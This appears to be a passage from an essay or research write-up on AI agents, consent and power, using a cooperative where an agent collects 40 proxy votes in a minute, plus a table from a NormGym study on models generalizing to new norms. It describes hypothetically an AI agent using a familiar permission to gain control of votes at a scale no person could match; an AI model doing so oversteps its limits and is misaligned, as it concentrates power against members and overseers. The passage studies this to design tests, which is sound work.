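In the cooperative, someone other than the agent should put the question to the members and give them time to discuss it before they vote. The agent shouldn't cast any proxies in that vote. These conditions restore some of the delay and conversation that protected the members when people collected proxies on foot. If the members still wanted to give the agent their votes after two weeks of open debate, their consent would mean far more than 40 signatures collected in a minute. It still wouldn't be conclusive, since the agent might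 have spent those two weeks influencing what they read.

It is also unclear who has to agree. People can waive some of the rules that protect them. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. and a New Year's party that all the affected neighbors have agreed to. Enforcing the ban that night would protect nobody. But control of the building's votes affects people outside the households that sign, including tenants without a vote and future residents. The members can ask the tenants, but not the future residents. They could at least make the grant expire after a year, so that whoever lives there then can decide again.

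Whether a duty to ask protects anyone also depends on whom the agent asks. If the agent asks only the treasurer, who controls the agent and so wants it to control the votes, her approval protects nobody. The agent should ask the body whose power is at stake, which here is the members' meeting. If it can't identify that body, it should probably leave things as they are until somebody can.

### Whether training carries over to new cases

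All of these methods require a model to apply what it has learned to new cases. Li and colleagues tested a limited form of this by training a 4-billion-parameter model on 33 of NormGym's arbitrary norms, separately for each family of norms. They then tested it on 17 other norms from the same families.

| What the model practiced | Both errands finished with no violation | Errands completed, ignoring violations |
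|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Picking the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choosing a permitted action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judging other agents' actions | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choosing actions and judging others | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The best result is about 7 successes in 51 tests. The trained model still learned almost nothing from what happened to other agents, and part of its improvement came from finishing more errands. The new norms were also similar to the old ones, such as a ban on a different door. Going from ordinary proxies to 40 proxies in a minute is a much bigger step. A larger model might do better, since the best models in NormGym followed far more of the norms even without this training.

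NormGym also doesn't show whether a model would recognize a new kind of power without warning that anything was at stake. A more direct test would give a model a community's ordinary records and a routine task, then let it use a familiar permission on a scale that no person could match. The model could go ahead, refuse or ask. Researchers should run the test both with the model gaining control and with the treasurer gaining it through the model, because a model that would never take the votes for itself might still collect all 40 for her if she asked.
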